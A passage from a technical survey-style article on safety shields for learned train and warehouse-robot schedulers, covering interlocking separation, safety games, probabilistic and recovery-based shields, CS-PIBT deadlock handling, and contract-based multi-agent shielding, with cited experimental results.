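The rate mainly describes hardware, whose parts fail at random and at speeds that engineers can estimate. A mistake in site data, by contrast, is present from the first day and takes effect whenever a particular combination of events occurs. For such mistakes, the standards prescribe working methods instead of a rate. EN 50128, long the European standard for railway control software, "highly recommends" formal methods, meaning mathematical techniques for specifying and checking a design, at levels 3 and 4. Ferrari, Mazzanti and colleagues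 (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design*, note that companies still make limited use of these methods. After comparing 13 tools, they concluded that the biggest obstacle for most of the tools is a poor fit with companies' existing development processes.

These methods work best on something small and explicit. When SafeCap finds a violation, it can show the engineer which lines of data and which part of the track plan caused it. A neural network has no line that corresponds to a particular signal or set of points. It also changes every time someone retrains it, while a station's interlocking data may stay the same for years.

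Engineers therefore have a strong reason to put the level 4 functions in a separate layer and keep the learned scheduler outside it. If the worst a scheduler can do is make a request that the interlocking rejects, its own errors can delay trains but not endanger lives, and it needs a much lower integrity level. The operator can then retrain it every week without repeating the safety proof. This holds only if the scheduler cannot change the interlocking's data or locks, and a fault in a shared computer or network cannot disable the checks.

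The component that guarantees safety must also get its information independently of the policy. The action mask that Zhang and colleagues used does part of an interlocking's job. But if a mask and a policy read train positions from the same database, one wrong entry affects both. An interlocking would still block the unsafe route because it has its own track detectors.

### When refusing a request is not enough

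On a railway, a protective component can safely refuse a train's next move because a train waiting at a red signal already holds the track it stands on. Many other vehicles cannot stop safely where they are. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a fast warehouse robot needs several more cells to come to rest. If a protective component only blocked their next command, they would keep moving and might hit each other.

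A shield or filter solves this by supplying a different command. It has to look further ahead than an interlocking does, because it must keep the vehicles in recoverable states, where some sequence of commands still avoids every conflict. That requires a model of how the vehicles move and what might disturb them, so engineers must trust the model as well as the code. A vehicle that brakes more weakly than the model assumes can leave the recoverable states even if the shield works as designed.

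The capacity lost to the shield also depends on the model, because the shield has to allow for everything the model permits. If one robot is following another into a narrow aisle and the model allows the first to break down at any moment, the shield must keep the second far enough back to stop in time. Most of the time the first robot keeps moving and the extra space is wasted. A model with fewer possible failures allows closer spacing, but its guarantee covers fewer of the failures that can happen on a real floor.

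Proving the policy itself collision-free would remove the need for a separate layer that blocks some of its moves. The proof would have to cover the network together with the moving vehicles, and networks small enough for that may schedule less well than larger ones. Any retraining would require a new proof. If the vehicles met conditions the proof didn't cover, the policy would still issue commands and nothing would check them. Where an independent layer is possible, a proof about the policy is more useful for showing that the policy will rarely or never request a move the layer has to refuse. Fewer refusals reduce delay, and collision-freedom still rests on the layer, which is simpler than the policy.

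## Building a shield for a discrete schedule

A shield has to keep the vehicles in recoverable states, so engineers must first identify those states. If the schedule has a finite number of states and actions, a computer can find them exactly by solving a game. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted this method from other kinds of control system to reinforcement learning.

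### A game against the environment

The two players are the scheduler and its environment. At each step the scheduler chooses an action, such as "brake" for a particular train. The environment then determines everything the scheduler doesn't control, such as whether another train moves off. The two choices produce the next state, and the scheduler loses if any state contains a conflict. The game treats the environment as an opponent, even though real surroundings aren't hostile, so that the result covers every event the model permits, however unlikely.

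Let δ(s, a, e) be the state that follows s when the scheduler takes action a and the environment makes move e. The computation has three steps:

1. Start with W₀, the set of all conflict-free states.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 on the smaller set until a pass removes nothing.

In symbols, each pass computes

Wₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₖ : there is an action a with δ(s, a, e) ∈ Wₖ for every e}.

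Wₖ holds the states from which the scheduler can avoid a conflict for at least k more steps. The number of states is finite and every pass except the last removes at least one, so the process must stop. The final set, W, is a fixed point, meaning that another pass would leave it unchanged. It contains exactly the recoverable states, which game theorists call the winning region. In each state s of W, the shield allows the actions

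A(s) = {a : δ(s, a, e) ∈ W for every e}.

### A train braking before a junction

Suppose a train is d cells from a junction cell that another train holds, where d = 1 means the junction is the next cell. The train moves v cells per step, with a top speed of 3. At each step the scheduler can command it to brake, hold its speed or accelerate, which changes v by at most one before the train moves. A train that keeps braking therefore moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on, and stops after v(v − 1)/2 cells. The environment controls when the other train leaves, with no limit on how long that takes, so in the worst case the junction stays occupied.

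The first pass removes the states in which even braking causes a collision in the next step. At v = 3, a braking train still moves two cells, so the pass removes the states with d = 1 and d = 2. At v = 2, it moves one cell, so the pass also removes the state with d = 1. The second pass removes v = 3, d = 3, because braking there leads to v = 2, d = 1, which the first pass removed, and holding speed would take the train into the junction. A third pass removes nothing. From v = 3, d = 4, for example, braking leads to v = 2, d = 2, then to v = 1, d = 1, and the train then stops one cell short of the junction.

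The table lists the commands that the shield allows in each state.

| Speed | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 3 | Unrecoverable (pass 1) | Unrecoverable (pass 1) | Unrecoverable (pass 2) | Brake |
| v = 2 | Unrecoverable (pass 1) | Brake | Brake | Brake or hold |
| v = 1 | Brake | Brake or hold | Brake or hold | Any |
| v = 0 | Stay still | Any | Any | Any |

Checking only the next step would accept v = 3, d = 3, because braking there avoids a collision for one more step. It would also let the train hold its speed at v = 2, d = 3, which would bring it to v = 2, d = 1, too close to stop. The shield allows only braking at v = 2, d = 3.

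Two passes were enough here, so an action is safe if the scheduler can still avoid a conflict for the next two steps. A top speed of 4 would need three passes, because the train would take longer to stop.

### Why the guarantee covers any policy

The proof is by induction. The system starts in W. In every state in W, the shield allows at least one action, because otherwise the last pass would have removed that state. Every action the shield allows leads back into W, whatever the environment does. The system therefore never leaves W, and no state in W contains a conflict.

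This argument doesn't depend on the policy, so the guarantee holds for an untrained network, and even for one that proposes full speed at every step.

The shield also blocks no more than it has to. It blocks an action only if the action could lead to a state outside W, where the environment can force a conflict whatever the scheduler does. Alshiekh and colleagues prove both properties, but only relative to the model. If the environment does something the model excludes, their construction treats it as a win for the scheduler, so the guarantee no longer holds. The shield also needs the current state, with no delayed or missing position reports.

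When a rule depends on what happened earlier, the state has to include that history. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow or run dry. Its valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres a second can flow in while it is open. The shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, because another 6 litres could arrive before it can close. The game therefore has to record the recent valve settings as well as the water level, which gives it 602 states. A traffic light with a minimum green time needs the same kind of record.

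Staying in W doesn't guarantee progress, because a deadlock that never leads to a conflict also counts as recoverable.

### Masking before the choice, or correcting after it

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses. A pre-shield, or mask, gives the policy the list A(s) to choose from. The action mask in Zhang and colleagues' platform scheduler is a simple example. A post-shield lets the policy propose any action, then replaces the proposal if it is not in A(s). Either way, the vehicles carry out only actions from A(s), so the guarantee is the same.

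Masking needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) notes that two widely used algorithms, proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept one. A post-shield works with any policy, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

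With a post-shield, the designer has to decide what replaces a blocked action. The simplest choice is a fixed action such as braking. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the policy rank several actions so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool that lets the user supply the replacement rule, which could pick the safe action that the policy values most.

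Correction also makes it unclear which action to credit during training. Suppose the policy proposes "hold", the shield brakes instead, and the train earns a reward for avoiding a collision. Braking should receive that reward, but the designer still has to decide how to reward "hold". The designer can penalise it or give it the same reward as braking. If both get the same reward, the policy may keep proposing "hold" because the shield makes it harmless. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield has to stay on after training either way, since neither option ensures that the policy stops proposing unsafe actions.

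In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested how policies trained with a shield behave after it is removed. They trained policies for a two-player version of the computer game Snake, some with a shield and some without. The shielded policies performed better during training, but in most of the experiments, once the shield was removed, they behaved less safely than policies that had trained without one. This happened even when each blocked action carried a penalty. An operator therefore can't rely on training with a shield to make a policy safe without it.

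### Effects on learning

A shield can speed up training because the policy doesn't spend time on actions that end in a collision. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this in four simulated settings. In one, a car learned to drive around a block, and its shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

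The way the shield corrected actions also affected which paths policies learned. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only a policy that ranked three actions instead of proposing one, and received no penalty for blocked actions, found the best path. The others settled on worse paths. In the Atari game Seaquest, shielding prevented every violation of the rules about when to surface but did not change the policy's score.

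More recent experiments have used hostile opponents. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone delivers a package on a grid while a second drone might do anything, even try to hit it. Over five training runs, the shielded drone never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded drone took. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after colliding many times.

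Pranger and Könighofer ran a similar test in which a patrolling adversary can catch the agent. The agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 for being caught and 0.01 for each step. In results averaged over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept away from the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and the number of catches rose steadily throughout training.

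These tests are better evidence about learning than about safety. Pranger and Könighofer's software, for example, generates the shield's model from the simulated grid, so the model and the simulator match. If the shield works as designed, the proof already rules out collisions, and the test mainly checks the code. On a real railway, engineers would have to write both the model and a program that translates sensor readings into the model's states, and either could be wrong.

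Shielding can also slow learning. A policy that never encounters a dangerous situation may generalise less well, and a strict shield may keep it away from the best routes. Alshiekh and colleagues show that convergence proofs for standard learning algorithms still hold, because the shield and the environment together form another environment of the same kind. This requires the shield's rules to stay fixed during training and, in general, the policy to receive the shield's internal state, such as the time since a valve last moved.

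### Probabilistic shields

Some dangers are impossible to exclude. If the model lets a train's brakes fail at any moment, very few states with a moving train are recoverable, and the shield allows almost nothing. A probabilistic shield gives such events a probability instead of treating them all as equally serious. For each action it computes

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a conflict that the scheduler can achieve from s′ onwards. The shield blocks the action if its risk exceeds a threshold. Designers often count only conflicts within a fixed number of steps, because a failure that can occur at any time will almost certainly occur eventually.

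A shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows an action that leads to a conflict one time in a hundred, so it limits the risk of conflict but does not guarantee collision-freedom. Pranger and Könighofer used thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on a grid where the agent could slip towards lava with probability 0.1. With both shields, agents still fell into the lava a small number of times during training. When no action meets the threshold, their shield allows the least risky one.

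Accepting some risk can improve performance. In another test from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wind had a 5% chance of pushing a drone off course at each step, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings and kept slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone. These two drones learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded and zero-threshold drones, but they crashed more often during training than the zero-threshold drone.

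### A limit per step is not a limit per run

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risk can build up over a run. Suppose a policy repeatedly chooses an action that has a 1% chance of causing an immediate conflict and is otherwise harmless. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows it every time. After 100 steps, the probability of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

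Heck, Macák and colleagues measured this effect in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026). In one task, a policy that ignored safety managed a device's power to serve as many requests as possible before the battery ran out. They set a limit of 0.01 on the total probability of reaching a bad state. A common type of probabilistic shield blocked nothing, so the probability was 0.479, the same as with no shield. A new shield that tracks risk over the whole run reduced it to 0.010 while allowing 79% of the policy's choices.

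The new shield starts by allowing only the safest actions and records what the policy proposes. After each episode, it adds a proposed choice to its list of permitted choices if the worst combination of choices on the list would still keep the total risk within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that updating the list during an episode could break the limit, even if every version of the list is safe on its own.

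They also prove that no shield can always enforce a whole-run risk limit above zero and leave every policy that meets the limit unchanged. Suppose a train goes to platform 1 or platform 2 with equal probability. At each platform the policy can wait safely or make a move that certainly causes a conflict, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. A policy that makes the dangerous move at only one platform, whichever it is, has a risk of 0.5 and meets the limit. To leave both such policies unchanged, the shield would have to allow the move at both platforms. But it would then also allow a policy that makes the move at both, which has a risk of 1. The shield has information only about the platform the train reached, so it cannot tell these policies apart. This problem does not arise with a limit of zero, because neither dangerous move is then acceptable.

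A designer who needs a whole-run limit therefore has to give up some freedom for the policy. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this by attaching a risk allowance q to every state. When the policy chooses an action, it also chooses the allowance for each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

- The average allowance afterwards, Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′), must not exceed the current allowance q(s).
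- No next state may receive an allowance smaller than its unavoidable risk m(s′).

For example, if the current allowance is 0.01 and an action leads to two equally likely states, the policy may assign 0.02 to one and 0 to the other, as long as the second has no unavoidable risk. The total risk then never exceeds the starting allowance.

In six simulated tasks, this method kept to its limits throughout training. The largest was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. Learning was usually only slightly slower than without a shield, but much slower in two tasks where the obvious route ran through lava and the policy had to find a safer one.

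### Recovery-based shields

A recovery-based shield uses a second policy, trained only to avoid danger, as its backup. In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the shield checks at each step t whether the probability of a conflict would stay below a small budget εₜ if the vehicle took the proposed action now and the backup policy took over afterwards. If it would, the vehicle takes the proposed action; otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

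The step budgets must sum to at most ε, the limit for the whole run. With a limit of 0.01 over 1,000 steps, an equal share would be 0.00001 per step. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the whole-run limit then holds for any task policy, as long as the checks are accurate and the backup policy meets the limit from the starting state. Because equal shares are usually too cautious, Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a version that deducts only the immediate risk taken at each step and carries the rest of the budget forward.

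The recovery-based shield earned more reward than the risk-allowance method on all four tasks used to compare them, with both given an exact model. On a small Pac-Man game, the recovery-based shield scored 0.995 and the risk-allowance method scored 0.966, and both exceeded the required 99% probability of staying safe. On a data-streaming task, the recovery-based shield's measured probability of staying safe was 95.1%, slightly below the required 96%, though the difference was about the size of the measurement error.

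With an exact model, the guarantee applies from the first training step. Goodall and Belardinelli's method can also learn the model from experience, but then the guarantee requires enough visits to every combination of state and action. For a railway, that would include rare combinations of delays and breakdowns, which are the hardest to collect data on.

### Too many states

The time needed to solve a safety game grows in proportion to the size of the model, but the model grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, because each state records the position and speed of all of them. With d from 1 to 10 and v from 0 to 3, the braking train has 40 states. Two such trains have 1,600 joint states, six have about 4 billion, and ten have about 10¹⁶. Storing one bit for each state of the ten-train model would take about 1,300 terabytes.

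*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best current methods can handle billions of states, which is enough for about six of these trains. Many tools handle far fewer. As of June 2026, the tool that Pranger and Könighofer describe lists every state individually, which limits it to small models.

One response is to leave out of the model everything that cannot affect a conflict. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues omit the coins from their Pac-Man model because the coins' positions don't affect whether a ghost catches the player. A railway model could likewise omit passenger numbers and connections. Engineers can also split one large shield into smaller ones for individual vehicles or areas.

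Another response is to compute the shield while the system runs. Könighofer and colleagues observe that many vehicles need to decide only at certain places. For example, a robot that has just entered a corridor has until the far end to choose its next turn. The shield uses this time to examine the states that could follow within a fixed number of steps, including every movement the model allows for other vehicles. It never analyses states that the system doesn't come near.

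This works only if the calculation finishes in time, and Könighofer and colleagues give no upper bound on how long it takes. They therefore recommend the method only where the vehicle can do something harmless in the meantime, such as wait. The number of states to examine also grows with the number of vehicles and the lookahead distance, so the method suits sparse decisions better than continuous ones.

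A fixed look-ahead also weakens the guarantee, because if it is too short, the shield can let a vehicle into a state like v = 3, d = 3, where a collision is inevitable but still more than one step away. A recovery-based check avoids this if its backup plan ends in a state that is certain to stay safe, such as standing still on track the train already holds. The check also takes less computation, because it follows one backup plan instead of exploring every later action the scheduler might take.

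For the braking train, checking only the backup plan "keep braking" gives exactly the same answers as solving the full game. If the train could also escape into a siding, the answers would differ, because a shield that considered only braking would forbid some states from which the siding could save the train. The guarantee would still hold, but the shield would intervene more often than necessary. A better backup plan reduces these extra interventions.

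### Over-caution

Even a shield that solves the full game can be too cautious in practice because it has to allow for rare events, and it becomes more cautious as uncertainty about other vehicles grows. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) give the example of an obstacle that can move one cell per step. After three steps it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of the small grids they used, so a shield that kept clear of all of them would leave little room to move.

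A shield can also leave a vehicle stuck when a safe route exists. Jin and colleagues trained a policy to cross a small grid, then blocked its usual path with four new obstacles. The agent hit one of them when it had no shield. A shield that replaced every unsafe action with "stop" prevented the collision, but the agent stayed in front of the obstacle because the policy kept proposing the same move.

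Their alternative searches for a better replacement when the policy proposes an unsafe action. The program simulates the next few steps with the shield active and updates its estimates of which safe actions lead towards the goal. Looking one step beyond the next move was enough to get the agent past the obstacles. Its paths were about 6% longer than the shortest possible, and each step took 1.15 seconds to compute. Looking one step further reduced this to about 5% but increased the computation time to 1.76 seconds per step.

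Stopping was the better choice in a second test, where a gate blocked the path until it opened at the third step. The simple shield waited and then took the shortest route, while the predictive shield's path was about 6% longer. If the gate had stayed closed much longer, waiting would have been slower. In both tests, the shield's safety check determined which actions were allowed, and the search affected only which of them the agent took. Designers can therefore improve the choice of replacement action without weakening the safety guarantee.

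## Keeping many vehicles apart without deadlock

A shield that solves a safety game for all vehicles at once soon becomes too large to compute as vehicles are added, and a warehouse may run hundreds of robots. Researchers in multi-agent path finding, which studies how to route many robots across a shared grid, therefore use simpler shields that check only the next step. If every robot can stop within one step, this check is enough to prevent collisions because all the robots can stay where they are in any conflict-free state, but getting them to their destinations is harder.

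### If a move would conflict, wait

Most learned policies for this problem run separately for each robot. At each step, the policy gives a probability for each of five actions: moving in one of four directions, or waiting. Two robots may then choose the same cell or try to swap places. Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search*, describe the usual remedy, a naive collision shield:

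1. Work out where each proposed move leads.
2. Change the action of every robot in a conflict to "wait".
3. Check again, because a robot that now waits may block another, and repeat until no conflict remains.

Each repeat stops at least one more robot, so the process must end. In the worst case all the robots wait, which is safe because they already occupy different cells.

The same rule can cause deadlock. Suppose a grid has cells 1, 2 and 3 in its top row and cells 4, 5 and 6 below them. Robot A is in cell 1 and must reach cell 3, while robot B is in cell 3 and must reach cell 1. Both propose cell 2, so the shield makes both wait. Robot C, in cell 4, proposes to move up into cell 1, but A is still there, so C waits too. Nothing has changed at the next step, so a policy that always picks its most probable action proposes the same moves again, and the robots stay stuck even though half the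 grid is empty.

Choosing actions at random can break the tie, but many attempts still fail. In *Decentralized Master-Mind*, Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) tested two robots that had to swap ends of a corridor with one side cell where either could step aside. They trained several policies on two expert solutions, one in which the first robot gives way and one in which the second does. Three policies that chose each robot's action independently produced a valid pair of actions only about half the time. In the other cases, both robots moved or both waited. Each policy had learned the right probabilities for each robot, but neither robot's random choice depended on the other's.

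Vyaltsev and colleagues developed DMM, which lets robots exchange provisional choices before they move. These exchanges raised the share of valid pairs to 94.8% with four rounds and 99.9% with twelve. DMM still doesn't rule out collisions, so the researchers note that it may need a separate shield.

### How CS-PIBT resolves conflicts

Veerapaneni and colleagues propose a better shield, CS-PIBT. It uses a planning method called priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), from Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2019), in *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding*. Instead of looking only at each robot's chosen action, CS-PIBT uses the policy's probabilities for all five:

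1. **Rank the actions.** The shield draws a random order of the five actions for each robot, in which more probable actions tend to come earlier.
2. **Set priorities.** Every robot has a different priority. In PIBT it rises by one at each step until the robot reaches its destination, then drops to a starting value below 1.
3. **Reserve a cell.** The robot with the highest priority reserves the cell its first choice leads to. No other robot may then enter that cell or swap places with it.
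4. **Pass on the priority.** If a robot without a move yet occupies that cell, it inherits the higher priority and chooses next. It may push a third robot in the same way.
5. **Backtrack.** If a pushed robot has nowhere to go, the robot that pushed it gives up the reservation and tries its next choice.

The shield repeats steps 3 to 5 until every robot has an action.

Suppose A has the highest priority on the six-cell grid. A reserves cell 2, so B takes its second choice and moves down to cell 6. C moves into cell 1 as A leaves. At the next step A reaches cell 3, and B can travel back along the bottom row.

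If B had waited in cell 3 instead, A would have pushed it at the next step. B would have inherited A's priority and had to leave, and because it could not swap with A, it would have moved to cell 6. Now suppose there is a dead-end bay to the right of cell 3, with robot D parked in it. If B tries to enter the bay, D has to leave, but D's only exit is cell 3, which A has reserved. The attempt fails, so B tries cell 6.

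The shield can always find moves that don't conflict, because all the robots can wait where they are. CS-PIBT therefore prevents collisions for any policy, however bad its rankings, as long as robots carry out their moves in step and can always wait.

Veerapaneni and colleagues compared the two shields on a 32-by-32 grid with obstacles in 10% of the cells. A run succeeded if every robot reached its destination and stayed there. They tested MAGAT, an established learned policy, and a much smaller network of their own.

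| Robots | MAGAT, naive shield | MAGAT, CS-PIBT | Small network, naive shield | Small network, CS-PIBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| 100 | 42% | 97% | not reported | 88% |
| 200 | 0% | 59% | not reported | 59% |
| 300 | not reported | 0% | not reported | 0% |

Both shields prevent every collision, so the difference comes entirely from how well the robots make progress. CS-PIBT also adds little computation. A fast implementation took 0.05 milliseconds per step for 200 robots.

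Success rates were lower when the shield always tried the most probable action first instead of using the random order in step 1. Pairs of robots were also often in livelock, moving back and forth between the same few cells without making progress.

These results do not show that a warehouse needs a learned policy. PIBT without learning, which ranks moves by their exact distance to the destination, solved 83% of cases with 200 robots. LaCAM, a search method that uses PIBT to generate moves, solved every case with up to 400 robots. However, using the learned policy MAGAT to choose between equally short moves cut total travel time by about 10% compared with LaCAM. Veerapaneni and colleagues also expect learned policies to be useful where exact distances are unavailable, since PIBT failed completely when they added errors of up to 10% to the distances.

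### When every robot is certain to arrive

On some maps, PIBT guarantees arrival as well as collision-freedom. Okumura, Tamura and Défago (2019), in *winPIBT*, give the condition: every pair of neighbouring cells must lie on a loop of at least three cells. Every robot then reaches its destination within

diam(G) × n steps,

where n is the number of robots and diam(G) is the longest of the shortest routes between any two cells. On the six-cell grid with three robots, the limit is 3 × 3 = 9 steps.

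The argument has three parts:

- The robot with the highest priority can always enter the neighbouring cell it chooses. If that cell is occupied, the robots on the loop push one another along until one enters an empty cell, or the whole loop rotates.
- This robot can therefore follow a shortest route to its destination, which takes at most diam(G) steps.
- Its priority then drops and another robot takes over. After at most n turns, every robot has arrived.

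The dead-end bay breaks the condition because the step between cell 3 and the bay is not on any loop. Suppose A has the highest priority and waits in cell 3 to enter the bay, while D waits to leave it. They cannot swap, and A's next-best choice is to stay in cell 3. Both priorities rise by one at each step, so A stays ahead of D and neither ever moves. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) attributes the fact that vehicles stay stuck in such dead ends to this unchanging order, and uses temporary priorities to free them.

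Even on a suitable map, the theorem doesn't guarantee that all robots will be at their destinations at the same time. One may arrive and then have to move aside for another. This matters little in a warehouse, where a robot gets a new task when it arrives, but it explains why PIBT can fail tests that require every robot to be at its destination at the end.

The theorem also doesn't cover a learned policy, which might rank moves so badly that the robot with the highest priority goes round in circles. Veerapaneni and colleagues say that CS-PIBT with a learned policy has no guarantee against deadlock. However, the proof depends only on how the shield ranks moves for the robot with the highest priority, so on a map that meets the condition, a designer could restore the guarantee by ranking that robot's moves by distance and letting the policy rank the other robots' moves.

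The learned policy can also be used inside LaCAM, which searches through combinations of robot positions and can back out of a deadlock before any robot moves. Given enough time and memory, LaCAM finds a solution whenever one exists. This combination raised the small network's success rate with 300 robots from 0% to 89%, but it needs a central planner.

### How shielding changes the ranking of policies

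Adding a shield can change which policy looks best in tests. In *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026) compared their policy, LC-MAPF, with other learned policies on four types of map. Without the CS-PIBT shield, LC-MAPF matched or beat every other policy's success rate. With the shield, MAPF-GPT-85M had the highest success rate on maps with random obstacles. HMAGAT solved the fewest cases on those maps, but its typical solution was the most efficient.

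CS-PIBT usually helped, but it made MAPF-GPT-85M worse in mazes with few robots. Each robot's recent actions are part of this policy's input. Vyaltsev and colleagues suggest that when CS-PIBT changed those actions, the policy received histories unlike any in its training data.

Even the results without CS-PIBT include some protection, because the simulator turns conflicting moves into waits, much like the naive shield. In a simulated warehouse with 160 robots, LC-MAPF solved every case, but the simulator blocked an average of 487 collisions per run. Someone who read only the success rate could think the policy avoids collisions by itself. Researchers should therefore report success with and without the shield, along with the number of interventions.

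### Vehicles that cannot stop within one step

Having every vehicle wait is no longer a safe fallback when vehicles have momentum. Suppose two robots approach each other in an aisle at three cells per step, with 10 empty cells between them. Under Nagai and Okumura's braking rule, each needs six cells to stop, so they will collide even if the shield brakes both immediately.

PIBT also assumes that a robot can leave its cell as soon as another pushes it. Nagai and Okumura model warehouse robots that cannot move sideways and, in most tests, need two steps for a quarter turn. The original PIBT solved 76% of cases with five of these robots, 20% with ten and none with 20.

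The multi-step version reserves a whole path for each robot, typically six steps long. A robot that cannot find a free path brakes along its stop path. If a new reservation would cross the stop path of a robot that has no plan yet, that robot inherits the higher priority and plans next. The robots carry out one step and then plan again. This method solved every case with up to 20 robots.

Replanning after each step was essential. When Nagai and Okumura combined the method with LaCAM, it solved every case with 200 robots. A version that committed to all six steps at once solved none, even with 50 robots, probably because the robots moved into positions they could not leave.

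Reserving several steps ahead does not guarantee collision-freedom, because each robot also needs a safe place to be when its reservation ends. Okumura, Tamura and Défago give a rule for this when robots can stop immediately. Two reserved paths must not conflict while both last, and the longer path must not use the shorter path's final cell after the shorter one ends. The robot with the shorter path can then stay in its final cell for as long as necessary.

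For vehicles with momentum, each reservation must also end at a standstill. The shield should therefore allow a move only if the stop path after it is free. The safe fallback is then for every vehicle to follow its stop path instead of waiting. In the aisle, the first robot to reach three cells per step would hold six of the 10 empty cells. The other would have four, enough to stop from two cells per step but not from three, so the shield would not let it exceed two.

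This prevents collisions but not deadlock. Nagai and Okumura's planner often failed in a warehouse with corridors one cell wide, but solved every case in a similar warehouse with corridors two cells wide. Surprisingly, success rates rose when they banned robots from entering a cell as another left it. They suspect that the ban prevents tightly packed queues. The ban also removes PIBT's guarantee that robots will reach their goals, because robots filling a loop can move only if each enters a cell as the robot ahead leaves it.

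Timing is also a problem, because PIBT assumes that all robots move at the same time. In a trial of LC-MAPF with three real robots, Vyaltsev and colleagues split each step into a turn and a forward move, and no robot moved forward until all had finished turning. *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) instead adapts PIBT to actions of different durations.

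### Splitting a shield among vehicles

Robots need to communicate to run CS-PIBT. Veerapaneni and colleagues call it decentralised because only robots in a conflict have to coordinate, but in dense traffic one chain of pushes can involve a large share of the fleet, and the chain cannot finish if the network fails. An alternative is to compute a separate mask for each vehicle in advance, which the vehicle can then apply without communicating.

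Keeping vehicles apart is difficult because one vehicle's safe actions depend on what the others do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with two agents, which could be two trains at a junction. Each chooses 1 for "go" or 0 for "wait", and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. A central shield can allow (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1).

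Now suppose each train has its own mask, which must be safe whatever the other train does. "Go" is unsafe for either train if the other might also go, so both masks allow only "wait". The only joint action left is (0,0), and neither train ever moves. If the second train is guaranteed always to wait, the first can safely choose either action. This restores (1,0) and still excludes (1,1).

A permanent promise to wait would strand the second train, so a practical promise would last only until the first train had cleared the junction. Adalat and colleagues use a logic that can express such a promise, but they left "until" rules out of their experiments to limit the search.

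### Certifying the promises together

A contract contains one promise for each vehicle. Adalat and colleagues certify it before training:

1. They check that the promises together imply the safety rule for the whole system.
2. They combine the model of the vehicles with a small monitor for each promise, which records whether the vehicle could still keep it.
3. They solve a version of the safety game in which each vehicle receives its own list of allowed actions. Every combination of actions from those lists must lead to another state where all the promises can continue to hold.
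4. If the starting state passes, each vehicle receives its own list as a mask.

The proof uses induction over time. All the promises hold at the start, and every permitted combination of actions preserves them for another step. The argument is therefore not circular, even though each vehicle relies on promises that the others can keep only if it keeps its own. Each vehicle must also be able to work out its current mask from its own observations.

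During training, a program tries different contracts from a library and favours those that earn the team more reward. It changes contracts only between episodes. Every contract in the library is already certified, so a poor one may reduce the reward but cannot break the safety rule.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. The Flatland test used two trains on a single-track layout in a 7-by-3 grid, with no breakdowns and a limit of 12 steps. Flatland already prevents collisions, so the safety rule was that neither train may ever deadlock. The search examined 4,097 contracts and certified 337, only two of which required more than the basic rule. The largest search, for a line of cars, examined 12,001 contracts and certified 22.

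On Flatland and two other tasks, ordinary separate shields also worked, but contracts led to higher reward, close to that of a centrally shielded policy. In the remaining three tasks, worst-case masks could not enforce the chosen rule without blocking essential actions. In one of these tasks, two robots hold doors open for a third, which must always have a way back. If the third robot cannot rely on the doors staying open, its mask has to keep it out of the doorways.

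The tests are small, with two or three learning vehicles each. Splitting the shield removes the need to communicate during operation, but certification still uses a joint model of all the vehicles, so it faces the same limit on size as a central shield. The reported training times also exclude the time spent building the contract library. The Flatland result therefore shows that the method can prevent deadlock on a small layout, but gives little evidence about a railway with hundreds of trains.

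Adalat and colleagues compare contracts with two earlier ways of splitting a shield. A factorised method by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis starts with one safe joint action and adds actions to each vehicle's list as long as every combination stays safe. At the junction, it could start from (0,0) and add "go" for the first train, but could not then add "go" for the second. The resulting masks are less strict than worst-case masks, but the order in which the method adds actions may decide which train can go, even if letting the other train go would earn more reward.

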